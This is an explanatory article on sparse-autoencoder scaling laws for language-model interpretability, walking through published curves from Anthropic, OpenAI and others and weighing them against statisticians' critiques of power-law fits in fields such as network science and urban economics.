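# How far to trust scaling laws for interpretability tools when planning AI safety work

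## What is a scaling law for an interpretability tool?

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, whereas most other testing examines only the network's outputs. Since 2023, one of its main tools for language models such as GPT-4 or Claude has been the sparse autoencoder, a small network that turns a model's internal numbers into a much longer list of numbers. Nearly all the numbers in this list are zero on any given piece of text, and people can try to label them one at a time. Larger sparse autoencoders reproduce the model's internal numbers more accurately, and a scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, for how accuracy improves with the autoencoder's size. Such a formula interests people who plan AI safety work because they would like to know in advance whether the tool will still work well on larger models.

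### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and the numbers the layers compute are the model's activations. Most scaling studies take their activations from the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines as the sum of a token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. This sum is a vector from which the next layer takes its input. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

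Researchers can record every neuron in a network at once, and silence or stimulate any of them, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out. But one neuron rarely means one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, in a very small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A single entry of the residual stream is even less likely to have a meaning of its own, because an engineer could rotate the axes of the whole space, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

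### More features than dimensions

The usual explanation assumes that a model represents each feature, a property such as "this text is in French", as a direction in activation space. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are *almost* at right angles, since their number grows exponentially with the dimension. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks use these almost-perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, every feature with an overlapping direction appears to be slightly present too.

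Interference is tolerable when features are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a single number carries two features. The first feature pushes the number up by 1 and the second pushes it down by 1. Reading a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each feature appears independently on 1 percent of tokens, that happens on one token in 10,000. This method works only because it treats positive and negative values differently. A purely linear readout of the same number never recovers more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are.

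Trained networks do find arrangements of this sort, at least small ones. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

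It is uncertain how far this carries over to a full-sized language model, as the toy-model researchers said. Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a real model's features overlap. Shi and colleagues note that rotating two perpendicular features by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both, even though the features still do not overlap. The features of a real model are also mostly unknown, so researchers have to estimate their directions from activations, and the sparse autoencoder is one way to do so.

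### Building a sparse autoencoder

If an activation vector is a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large set, then the job is to find the set and to say which few are in play on each token. The version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline does this in two lines. Write x for the activation vector of the subject model, the language model under study:

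z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed offset b_pre from x, multiplies by a matrix W_enc with n rows, and adds a second offset to give n scores, one for each latent. A latent is a unit of the autoencoder with its own direction in activation space. The activation rule, ReLU, replaces every negative score with zero, which gives each latent's value. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each latent's direction by that latent's value, sums the results, and adds b_pre back to give x̂, the rebuilt activation.

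Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make a loss small, averaged over a great many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term is the squared difference between the true and rebuilt vectors. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes the total activity of the latents, which discourages the autoencoder from using many at once. Nobody specifies in advance what any latent should stand for.

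TopK, a different activation rule, keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero, so the loss needs no penalty. A third rule, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own learned threshold. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it for a set of autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

In a small example, each activation has two entries, and the four latents point right (1, 0), up (0, 1), left (−1, 0) and down (0, −1). The offsets are zero, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. The activation (4, 3) then gets the scores 4, 3, −4 and −3. ReLU keeps the first two, and the decoder rebuilds (4, 3) exactly.

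With λ = 1, the penalty makes training favour a slightly worse reconstruction. A perfect reconstruction has a loss of 0 + 7 = 7, while shrinking the two active values to 3.5 and 2.5 lowers the loss to 0.5 + 6 = 6.5. Gao and colleagues cited avoiding this shrinkage as one reason for adopting TopK. With k = 2, TopK rebuilds (4, 3) exactly, and training does not favour shrinking either value. With k = 1, only the right-pointing latent stays on, so the rebuilt vector is (4, 0) and the squared difference is 9.

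This example includes all the quantities that scaling laws relate. Dictionary size, n, is the number of latents, which is 4 here. Sparsity is the number of latents active on one token, so a smaller number means a sparser code. TopK fixes this number at k, but under ReLU it varies from token to token, so researchers report the average, L0.

A squared difference of 9 is large for a short vector and small for a long one, so researchers divide it by the squared error they would get from always guessing the average activation. If the average in the toy case is (0, 0), that guess has a squared error of 4² + 3² = 25, and the reconstruction error is 9/25 = 0.36. Some papers instead report explained variance, which is one minus the reconstruction error, or 0.64 here. In practice, both are averages over many tokens.

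Now add a fifth latent pointing along (0.8, 0.6), and keep k = 1. Its score is 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 5, the highest of the five, and alone it rebuilds (4, 3) exactly. The error on this activation drops from 0.36 to zero with no loosening of sparsity, because a larger dictionary offers a closer match. (The new latent may correspond to a real feature of the subject model or only to a common blend of two others, and the drop in error is the same either way.)

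Real dictionaries are much larger. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with up to 131,072 latents on 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained their largest, with about 34 million latents, on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. On average, fewer than 300 of those latents were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 percent of the variance. Dictionary size counts every latent, including those that have stopped responding to anything, which made up roughly 65 percent of the latents in that dictionary.

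### The curve

Training at this size is expensive. Templeton and colleagues wanted to know how much an extra unit of computing power would improve the result, and how to divide it between more latents and longer training. Research on language models already had a method for such questions, which is to train a range of sizes, plot the error and fit a simple curve. The usual curve has the form

L(n) = A n^(−a) + B

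where L is the reconstruction error at dictionary size n. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, used an equivalent formula for models of images, video and mathematics, and their names for its two parts have stuck. The first term is the reducible error, the part that shrinks as n grows. The second, B, is the irreducible error or floor, which no increase in n would remove. The exponent a sets how fast the reducible part shrinks, and A sets its overall height. All three constants belong to a particular sparsity. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, accordingly write each of them as a function of k.

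Some invented numbers make the behaviour easier to see. Let A = 40, a = 0.5 and B = 0.10.

| Dictionary size n | Reducible error | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 40,000 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 160,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 640,000 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 2,560,000 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.125 |

Each fourfold increase in n halves the reducible error. On logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal multiples, the reducible error falls along a straight line, because the logarithm of A n^(−a) is log A − a log n, which is a line with slope −a. The first fourfold increase cuts the total error by 40 percent and the last by only 17 percent, so the curve for total error levels out towards 0.10.

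The smaller the exponent a, the more latents it takes to reduce the error. Halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/a) times as many latents, which is 4 times for a = 0.5, 16 times for a = 0.25 and about 1,000 times for a = 0.1. Henighan and colleagues, who measured how loss falls with the size of the model itself, list exponents of 0.24 for tiny images and 0.07 for text. Halving the reducible loss would then take a model about 18 times larger for tiny images and about 20,000 times larger for text. They could not obtain a meaningful estimate of the floor for text, even with data from their largest models.

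The constant A tends to get more attention than it deserves. Taken literally, it is the reducible error of a dictionary with a single latent. In the invented example that would be 40, which is forty times the error from guessing the average. No sensible autoencoder does that badly, so the formula doesn't hold for very small dictionaries. It also doesn't show the size at which it stops holding for large ones.

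### Inside and outside the measured range

Interpolation uses a fitted curve to estimate the error at a size between those measured. Extrapolation uses the curve outside the measured range, and it depends far more on having the right formula. Suppose someone has measured only the 40,000 and 160,000 rows of the table and joins them with a straight line on logarithmic axes, ignoring the floor. At 80,000 latents, the line gives an error of 0.245, close to the true curve's 0.241. At 41 million latents, the line gives 0.04, while the true curve gives 0.106.

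Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) tried both uses on real sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*. They made 96 training runs on one layer of Llama-3.1 8B, an openly available model, with dictionary sizes from 16,000 to 128,000 and three training budgets. Their formula has a term for training data as well as one for dictionary size. When they fitted it to the smallest and largest budgets, it predicted explained variance at the middle budget with a typical error of 0.003.

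They then fitted it to the three smaller dictionaries and predicted the largest. The prediction worked at the largest training budget but less well at the smaller ones, where the largest dictionary had not had enough training to reach its plateau. It also covered only one doubling in size, from 64,000 latents to 128,000. The floor in such a fit is itself an extrapolation. Theirs corresponds to a reconstruction error of 0.24, while the lowest error in any of the 96 runs was 0.28.

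A safety planner has to look further ahead than one doubling, and the subject model will change in the meantime. Gao and colleagues found that, at fixed sparsity, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error, and that the exponent also got worse. Compute also grows faster than the dictionary, because it scales with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. A dictionary four times larger that also needs twice as many steps takes eight times as much compute. On the invented curve, that eightfold increase would take the dictionary from 640,000 to 2,560,000 latents and reduce error from 0.15 to 0.125, but no amount of compute would reduce it to 0.09. Lower error may not mean a better understood model, since error is only a proxy for understanding. The planner's first question is whether, if models keep growing, people can use curves like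 this to predict how well they will be able to understand those models, and at what cost.

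## How were the published scaling laws obtained?

Anthropic and OpenAI published the first curves in 2024. Anthropic's interpretability team wanted to know how best to spend a fixed computing budget on one very large dictionary. A team at OpenAI wanted a formula for how reconstruction error depends on both dictionary size and sparsity. The two teams plotted different quantities, so their curves can't be compared directly.

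### Loss against compute at Anthropic

The earlier analysis appeared in Anthropic's April 2024 *Circuits Updates*, a collection of short research notes. The researchers trained autoencoders on activations from the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer (the standard design for language models). They tried many combinations of dictionary size and number of training steps, and kept the learning rate, batch size and other settings fixed. For each level of compute, they looked for the combination with the lowest loss. Joining those minima gives a curve of the best achievable loss against compute and shows how to divide the compute between more latents and longer training.

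The loss on this curve is the training loss, which adds 5 times the penalty on latent activity to the squared error. A lower value can come from better reconstruction, less activity, or both. The loss is also a poor guide to the number of active latents (L0). In some cases, Anthropic found that training twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and the penalty by less than 1 percent but cut L0 by 30 percent. L0 matters when comparing errors. With 131,072 latents on the residual stream of a four-layer model, a penalty weight of 2 gave an L0 of 82 and a reconstruction error of 0.095, while a weight of 10 gave an L0 of 9 and an error of 0.255.

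The researchers asked readers to treat the notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. They expected the details of the trends to vary with the subject model and the layer, but thought many of the qualitative patterns would hold more broadly.

A month later, Templeton and colleagues described the same kind of sweep in their work on Claude 3 Sonnet. Over the range they tested, the lowest achievable loss fell approximately as a power law in compute, and the best learning rate fell as another power law. The best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. For the run with 34 million latents, they used the compute trends to set the number of training steps for their budget. They then used the learning-rate trend to choose a narrow band of values to try, and kept the one with the lowest loss.

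This is a fairly undemanding use of a scaling law, because the curve only has to rank neighbouring settings in roughly the right order, and a small mistake reduces efficiency only a little. Predicting the error of a dictionary for a model that doesn't exist yet is much more demanding. Outsiders can't try that with Anthropic's curves, because the account of the fit gives no exponents, and the company left the units off certain plots and withheld Sonnet's size, citing safety and competition.

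### Dead latents

The Sonnet runs also show a problem with using dictionary size as the horizontal axis. Both companies counted a latent as dead if it had not been active for 10 million tokens. At the end of training, Templeton and colleagues found these shares:

| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Working latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
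| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many working latents. The April notes gave little reason to expect this. Anthropic had reported that fewer than 1 percent of latents were dead after training with essentially the same recipe, and had therefore dropped the usual remedies for dead latents.

If the share of dead latents rises with n, the measured curve flattens partly because training is failing, so its shape depends on the training recipe as well as the subject model.

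In tests without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI saw up to 90 percent of latents die. They made two changes to reduce this. They started each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, so that at first it responds to the same direction it writes. They also added a second loss term that trains the dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. This term gives the dead latents a training signal again and adds about 10 percent to the compute. In their largest dictionary, with 16 million latents, only 7 percent were dead.

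### Two ways to train on GPT-4

Gao and colleagues took their GPT-4 activations from a single layer, five-sixths of the way through the network. They wanted a layer late enough to contain many features but not yet specialized for predicting the next token. They fed in text 64 tokens at a time, rescaled every activation vector to length 1, and used TopK to hold sparsity fixed while they varied dictionary size.

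They then trained in two ways. One followed Anthropic's approach and looked for the lowest error at each compute budget, whether or not training had finished. The version of the paper that Gao and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025 shows the result as

L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084)

where C is compute as a fraction of what OpenAI spent on pretraining GPT-4. A budget of one ten-millionth of that amount gives an error of 0.307, and ten times as much gives 0.269. The smallest autoencoders fell off the trend.

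The team called this approach "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders. People use a language model for its predictions, so they want a lower loss, but they use an autoencoder for its latents, and the reconstruction is only a means of getting them. A larger dictionary can also reach a lower error more easily at the same k, because the choice of active latents can carry more information. There are about 2^426 ways to choose 32 latents from 131,072, and about 2^650 ways to choose 32 from 16.8 million. Some of the fall in error comes from this looser bottleneck. The objection seems to apply to any comparison of errors across dictionary sizes, including the one the team preferred.

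The preferred approach was to train each autoencoder to convergence, meaning until its error had stopped improving to within a small tolerance. This estimates the best reconstruction the method can reach at a given size, however much compute that takes. It also avoids underestimating large dictionaries by training them too little.

The team found that the number of tokens needed for convergence rose with the dictionary size n, roughly as n^0.65 for GPT-4 and n^0.6 for GPT-2 small, a much smaller and older OpenAI model. The fits were noisy, especially for GPT-4, because the number of tokens also depends on the learning rate and the team had tried only a coarse set of learning rates.

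An exponent below 1 means the number of tokens needed grows more slowly than the number of latents. A dictionary ten times larger needs about 4.5 times as many tokens, which leaves fewer than half as many per latent. A dictionary a thousand times larger gets about 9 percent as many tokens per latent. Only the k latents active on a token learn from it through the main loss. If the trend continued forever, training per latent would shrink towards zero, so Gao and colleagues concluded that the trend "must break at some point", but they couldn't say where. Anyone who extends the 0.65 trend to a much larger dictionary will probably underestimate how many tokens it needs.

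### The joint formula

The converged runs gave the formula that later papers cite. It covers dictionary size and sparsity at once:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k log k + β_n log n + γ log k · log n) + exp(ζ + η log k)

The logarithms are natural, and the fitted coefficients for GPT-4 are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. Gao and colleagues reported the same values in the ICLR version.

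The formula looks worse than it is. The first exponential is the reducible error and the second is the floor. With k fixed, it becomes the familiar A n^(−a) + B, where

- A = exp(α + β_k log k)
- a = −(β_n + γ log k)
- B = exp(ζ + η log k)

Because γ is negative, the exponent a gets larger as k increases, so extra latents help more when more of them can be active at once. The floor also falls as k increases, because η is negative.

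For k = 32 and n = 16.8 million, about the size of OpenAI's largest dictionary, the exponent is 0.017 + 0.042 × ln 32 = 0.163. The constant A is exp(−0.50 + 0.26 × ln 32) = 1.49. Raising 16.8 million to the power −0.163 gives 0.067, and multiplying by A gives a reducible error of 0.100. The floor is exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × ln 32) = 0.199. The total predicted error is therefore 0.299, and the floor makes up two-thirds of it.

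The same arithmetic at other sparsities gives:

| k | Exponent | Growth in n that halves the reducible error | Floor | Total error, 131,072 latents | Total error, 16.8 million latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.163 | 71 times | 0.199 | 0.419 | 0.299 |
| 128 | 0.221 | 23 times | 0.177 | 0.336 | 0.231 |
| 512 | 0.279 | 12 times | 0.157 | 0.272 | 0.187 |

According to the formula, at k = 32 a dictionary of 16.8 million latents already achieves most of the error reduction possible from increasing dictionary size. Halving the remaining reducible error would take about 1.2 billion latents and lower the total error only to 0.249.

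But 0.299 is a prediction that nobody has measured. OpenAI trained a dictionary with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens, but didn't have the compute to train it to convergence and left it out of the series. The plot of the joint fit covers dictionaries of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 latents, so the prediction is for a dictionary more than a hundred times larger than any in the plot. At that distance, even rounding matters. The coefficients are printed to two figures, so the reducible part could be about 6 percent higher or lower.

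The formula also applies only when k is small. As k approaches the number of entries in the activation vector, the autoencoder has enough active directions to reconstruct almost anything. In GPT-2 small, whose activation vectors have 768 entries, error became much less sensitive to dictionary size at k = 512. Many latents were also active on a large share of tokens, which defeats the purpose of a sparse code.

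The floor is the most puzzling part. Gao and colleagues hadn't expected one, since an arbitrarily large autoencoder can reconstruct its input perfectly. Even with k = 1, it could keep a separate latent for every direction an activation might take. They added the floor because the fits were substantially better with it, and suggested that some of the activation may be close to unstructured noise. (Whether other curve shapes would fit as well is a separate question.)

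The compute fit also has a lower floor (0.09) than the joint formula, which levels off at 0.157 even at k = 512. With unlimited compute, one could train an unlimited dictionary to convergence, so one would expect the two floors to be similar. They differ by about a factor of two, which is a good reason not to treat either number as a known property of GPT-4.

### Fits to other activations

Several groups have since fitted their own curves, often without a floor. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studied embeddings, single vectors that each summarize a whole text. At k = 16, it gives an error of 0.61 n^(−0.12) for astronomy abstracts and 0.67 n^(−0.13) for computer science abstracts. OpenAI's formula has a similar exponent, 0.133, at the same sparsity, but that exponent describes only the part of the error above the floor. The total error in OpenAI's formula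 falls more slowly, with a slope of about 0.085 near 10,000 latents.

The same difficulty affects *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a study of transcoders. Transcoders are similar to sparse autoencoders, but they predict the output of part of a model from its input. With k = 10 per layer, error fell as n^(−0.16) between n = 8,192 and n = 32,768 latents, or about 11 percent per doubling. The paper describes its exponents as being of the same order as those implied by OpenAI's formula. That formula gives about 5 percent per doubling over the same sizes, though k = 10 is below the values of k that OpenAI plotted. The exponents for k are closer. With 32,768 latents, the transcoders' error fell as k^(−0.13), and OpenAI's formula gives about k^(−0.14).

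Zaher and colleagues fitted the OpenAI formula separately at every layer of two of Google's Gemma models. At most layers, they had too few dictionary sizes to identify a floor, so they had to leave it out.

### Unique and repeated activations

All these curves depend on how much training data each dictionary received, and in 2026 Koriagin and colleagues made that dependence explicit. One stored activation from Llama-3.1 8B takes 8 kibibytes, so 1.28 billion fill about 9.5 tebibytes of disk. The researchers wanted to know whether they could store fewer activations and train on them repeatedly.

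Repeating a sample can't recover a feature that never appears in it. If a feature appears on one token in 10 million, a random sample of 10 million tokens has about a 37 percent chance of missing it. (This is only a rough guide, because real activations come in correlated sequences.) To measure the effect of repetition, the team fixed the total number of training tokens at 128 million, 640 million or 1.28 billion, and varied how many of them were unique, from all of them down to 1 in 128. Every run used k = 32.

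Their formula for explained variance subtracts two penalties from a ceiling:

EV = 0.760 − 0.328 D^(−0.486) − 0.440 N_eff^(−0.477)

D is dictionary size, and N_eff is an effective amount of data. The printed coefficients match the reported results when D is in thousands of latents and N_eff is in millions of activations. The effective amount is

N_eff = U [1 + R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

where U is the number of unique activations and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. The first pass counts in full and each repeat counts for less than the one before. R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value, and it shrinks as the dictionary grows, from about 24 for 16,000 latents to about 8 for 128,000.

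For a dictionary of 32,000 latents and a budget of 640 million tokens, R* is about 17. Making 16 passes over 40 million stored activations is then equivalent to training on about 436 million fresh ones, and lowers explained variance by only 0.004 compared with 640 million fresh ones. Making 128 passes over 5 million is equivalent to only about 88 million fresh ones and lowers explained variance by 0.03. Across their experiments, Koriagin and colleagues could cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 with little loss.

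The separate data term may be more useful than the saving for interpreting a scaling curve. At the largest budget, going from 32,000 to 128,000 latents raised the best explained variance from 0.681 to 0.720. At the smallest budget, the same increase raised it only from 0.661 to 0.673. Someone who had only the short runs might well conclude that the curve was flattening because it was close to its limit, when the larger dictionaries needed more training.

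The size exponent of 0.486 is also about three times OpenAI's value at the same k. If both exponents are accurate, halving the reducible error due to size takes about 4 times as many latents in Llama and 71 times as many in GPT-4. The models, layers and training recipes all differ, so the gap has no single obvious cause. Part of it may come from the fitting, because over an eightfold range of sizes, a large exponent with a high floor can give nearly the same curve as a small exponent with a low floor. Koriagin and colleagues also did only one training run per setting and reported no error bars, so the uncertainty in their exponent is unknown.

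## What do statisticians of complex systems object to in power-law claims?

Physicists, ecologists and economists were fitting power laws long before sparse autoencoders existed. Many of them worked on complex systems, such as cities, ecosystems and the internet, in which many parts interact. Quanta Magazine's *Scant Evidence of Power Laws Found in Real-World Networks* (2018) recounts that in the 1960s and 1970s, power laws played a key part in explaining phase transitions (abrupt changes, such as a magnet losing its magnetism) in a wide range of physical systems. A power law in a new place therefore looked like a sign of some simple, general mechanism, which gave researchers a reason to look for more of them.

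Statisticians objected that the only evidence for a power law was often a plot that looked straight on logarithmic axes. Their best-known objections concern power-law distributions, but the sparse-autoencoder laws are power-law relations between quantities, so part of the criticism doesn't apply to them.

### A recipe for distributions

In a power-law distribution, the probability of a value x is proportional to x^(−α). With α = 2.5, a value of 1,000 is about 316 times less likely than a value of 100. *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) is the standard guide to detecting such distributions. Most researchers at the time sorted their observations into bins, plotted the count in each bin on logarithmic axes, and fitted a line by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. They took its slope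 as the exponent.

Clauset and colleagues tried this on artificial data for which they knew the answer. They drew 10,000 random numbers from a power law with an exponent of exactly 2.5, once as whole numbers and once as continuous values, and estimated the exponent in several ways:

| Method | Whole numbers | Continuous values |
|---|---|---|
| Line through a histogram, equal bins | 1.5 | 1.39 |
| Line through a histogram, widening bins | 1.5 | 1.19 |
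| Line through the ranked values | 2.57 | 2.49 |
| Maximum likelihood | 2.49 | 2.50 |

An error of this size greatly changes the expected share of large values. About 3 percent of values are more than ten times the minimum if the exponent is 2.5, compared with 32 percent if it is 1.5. The standard error from the histogram method also didn't reveal the error. It was only 0.02, so the estimate of 1.19 was about 65 standard errors from the true value.

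Fitting a least-squares line to a log-log histogram goes wrong mostly at the far end, where a bin may hold one observation or none. Least squares assumes well-behaved noise around the line, which the logarithm of a very small count doesn't have. An empty bin has no logarithm, so it drops out of the plot. The remaining bins are those that happened to contain an observation, and they make the line too flat.

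The recipe that Clauset and colleagues proposed instead has three steps.

1. Estimate the exponent, and the value x_min above which the power law begins. For continuous data, the exponent is α = 1 + m / Σ ln(xᵢ/x_min), where m is the number of observations above x_min. (If x_min is 1 and the observations are 2, 4 and 8, the logarithms add up to 4.16 and α is 1.72, though anyone doing this in earnest should have at least 50 observations.) For x_min, choose the value that brings the fitted and observed cumulative distributions closest together.
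2. Check whether the power law is plausible. Generate a few thousand artificial data sets from the fitted law, fit each of them in the same way, and measure how far each one strays from its own fit. If no more than 10 percent stray further than the real data do, reject the power law.
3. Compare the power law with other distributions, such as the exponential or the log-normal (in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve). Work out how probable the data are under each, and test whether the difference could be due to chance.

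The third step is necessary because passing the second is only weak evidence for a power law. Samples of 100 observations from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential all looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes, and on average all three passed the plausibility test. A high R², the share of variance that a fitted line accounts for, is also weak evidence, because a log-normal can stay close to a power law over many orders of magnitude.

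The choice between formulas that fit equally well matters most for extrapolation. In a footnote, Clauset and colleagues warn that such formulas can give enormously different forecasts of very large earthquakes. The same risk applies to any fitted curve, whether or not it describes a distribution.

### Twenty-four data sets

Clauset and colleagues then applied the recipe to 24 data sets that other people had described as power laws. Seven failed the plausibility test, among them the intensities of Californian earthquakes, the sizes of wildfires and the fortunes of the richest Americans. After the comparison with other distributions, the verdicts were:

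| Support for a power law | Data sets | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | It fits, and none of the alternatives is plausible |
| Moderate | 10 | It fits, but so do other distributions |
| With cut-off | 10 | It does better with an extra factor that thins out the largest values |
| None | 3 | The data probably don't follow a power law |

The only good case was the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*. The populations of US cities are a typical moderate case. The power law covers only the largest 580 of 19,447 cities, towns and villages, and a log-normal fits those 580 just as well.

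In 2012, Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter used these results in *Science* to criticize power-law claims more broadly. They argued that most reported power laws cover too narrow a range, have too little statistical support and lack a convincing mechanism. By their account, the overwhelming majority of those properly tested had failed. They also pointed out that adding up many quantities with heavy tails (meaning that extreme values are fairly common) tends to produce a power-law tail, whatever the quantities are. We may therefore learn very little about a process from finding that it produces a power law.

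The economist Robin Hanson disagreed; to him the verdicts looked like resounding support for power laws. In a blog post, *Rah Power Laws*, he noted that only three of the data sets had less than moderate support, and that no other specific distribution did significantly better on any of those three.

Hanson was right that the summary in *Science* overstates the failures, since seven rejections out of 24 are not an overwhelming majority. But he reached his count of three failures by treating every "with cut-off" verdict as a success, including four data sets for which the pure power law had failed the plausibility test. Cosma Shalizi replied that the cut-off suppresses the gigantic events that make power laws alarming, and Hanson accepted that this reduced his worst-case fears. Someone who only wants to describe the existing data can treat the cut-off as a small amendment, but it matters much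 more for extrapolation, because power laws with and without it differ most at the largest values, where data are scarce.

### The dispute over networks

Researchers have had a similar argument about networks. They call a network scale-free if the number of links per node follows a power-law distribution, and many had claimed that most real networks are scale-free. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, applied the recipe to 928 data sets, from social networks to protein interactions. Only 4 percent met their strictest definition of scale-free, and 49 percent met none of their definitions. In 88 percent, a log-normal fitted at least as well as a power law.

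Albert-László Barabási, who helped start the field in 1999, answered an early version of this work in *Love is All You Need* (2018). He showed that the number of links per node in several real networks looks nothing like what a purely random network would produce. This rules out only the purely random network, which is a weak alternative to a power law.

Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, raised a better objection. Real networks are noisy, so they will rarely follow an exact power law above some threshold, just as objects on Earth rarely move as they would without friction. In their analysis, 49 percent of the undirected networks they examined met a looser definition, which requires only the far tail to approach a power law. They acknowledge that no test on a finite sample can confirm or refute that a distribution meets this definition. For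 any sample size, some distributions that meet it will look as though they don't, and vice versa.

Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, describes two camps, one interested in what a network would become if it grew forever and the other in the finite network at hand. He notes that a network may pass the test while small and fail it once large. A safety planner belongs in the second camp, because planning depends on the error at a particular, finite dictionary size.

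### Distributions and relations

The curve L(n) = A n^(−a) + B describes how one quantity depends on another, whereas a distribution describes how often each value of a single quantity occurs, such as the size of a wildfire. In the sparse-autoencoder papers, the researchers choose the dictionary size and then measure the error. They therefore don't fit the slope to a histogram, where sparse data at the far end could distort it.

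Shalizi, who helped write the recipe for fitting power-law distributions, treats power-law relations between variables differently. *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (Shalizi, 2011) fits such a relation by ordinary least squares on logarithms. With enough data, this method gives the right exponent even if the noise doesn't follow a bell curve, although its standard errors are unreliable. A footnote adds that the same method does not work for distributions. The case in which least squares turned an exponent of 2.5 into 1.19 involved a distribution, so it is not a reason to dismiss the sparse-autoencoder laws, which are relations between variables.

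This defence is limited. Least squares finds the right exponent if the relation is a power law, but it also returns an exponent for any other curve, so getting an exponent doesn't show whether a power law fits the data better than its rivals. Shalizi's study of American cities is the closest precedent for testing this on a relation between two variables.

### The output of American cities

Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and their collaborators reported that many properties of cities grow as powers of population. The exponent for the total economic output of US cities was about 1.12, so larger cities produce more per person. Shalizi fitted the same relation to 2006 data for 366 metropolitan areas and got the same exponent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.10 to 1.15. The fit looked excellent, with an R² of 0.96.

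He then divided each city's output by its population. If total output is c N^1.12, where N is population, output per person must be c N^0.12. The law and the cities are the same, so a strong relation should remain strong, but R² fell to 0.24.

The original R² of 0.96 was high mainly because big cities have more people in them. The logarithm of total output is the logarithm of output per person plus the logarithm of population, and across these cities the variance of the second is about 16 times that of the first. Shalizi calculated that R² for total output would still be 0.94 if output per person were unrelated to city size, so the power law contributed only the increase from 0.94 to 0.96.

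He also fitted other curves to output per person. The logistic is an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off.

| Curve | What happens as cities grow | Typical error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same value for every city | Nothing | 30% | 0 |
| Power law | Each doubling adds about 9 percent | 26.1% | 0.24 |
| Logarithm | Each doubling adds the same number of dollars | 26.3% | 0.23 |
| Logistic | Output per person levels off | 25.7% | 0.26 |

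The three curves give very different predictions for a city larger than any in the data, but Shalizi found that they fit the data almost equally poorly. The logistic curve fit slightly better than the power law. A gap of that size would arise only about 1 percent of the time if the power law were true, but he warned against reading much into such a small difference.

Shalizi made the same point more directly with a simulation. He generated artificial cities from the logistic curve, using the real populations and adding realistic scatter, and then fitted a power law to their total output. Over many repetitions, the median exponent was 1.12, with 95 percent of estimates between 1.10 and 1.15, and the median R² was 0.96. The simulated data reproduced all the published evidence for a power law, even though they came from a curve that levels off.

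Suppose output per person grows as N^0.12, where N is a city's population, and a logarithmic curve matches it at two populations, the second 100 times the first. Between those populations, the curves differ by at most 4 percent. Individual cities deviate from the trend by about 26 percent, so detecting the difference would take a great many cities. At a population 100 times larger than the second, the curves differ by 18 percent, and the gap keeps growing.

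In *The hypothesis of urban scaling*, Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn (2013) replied to this criticism. They conceded that other curves often fit city data as well as a power law, since the data cover only three or four orders of magnitude. But they thought the logarithmic curve had absurd consequences, because it goes negative below some population. When fitted to patents in US cities, the curve predicts none in towns of fewer than about 200 people.

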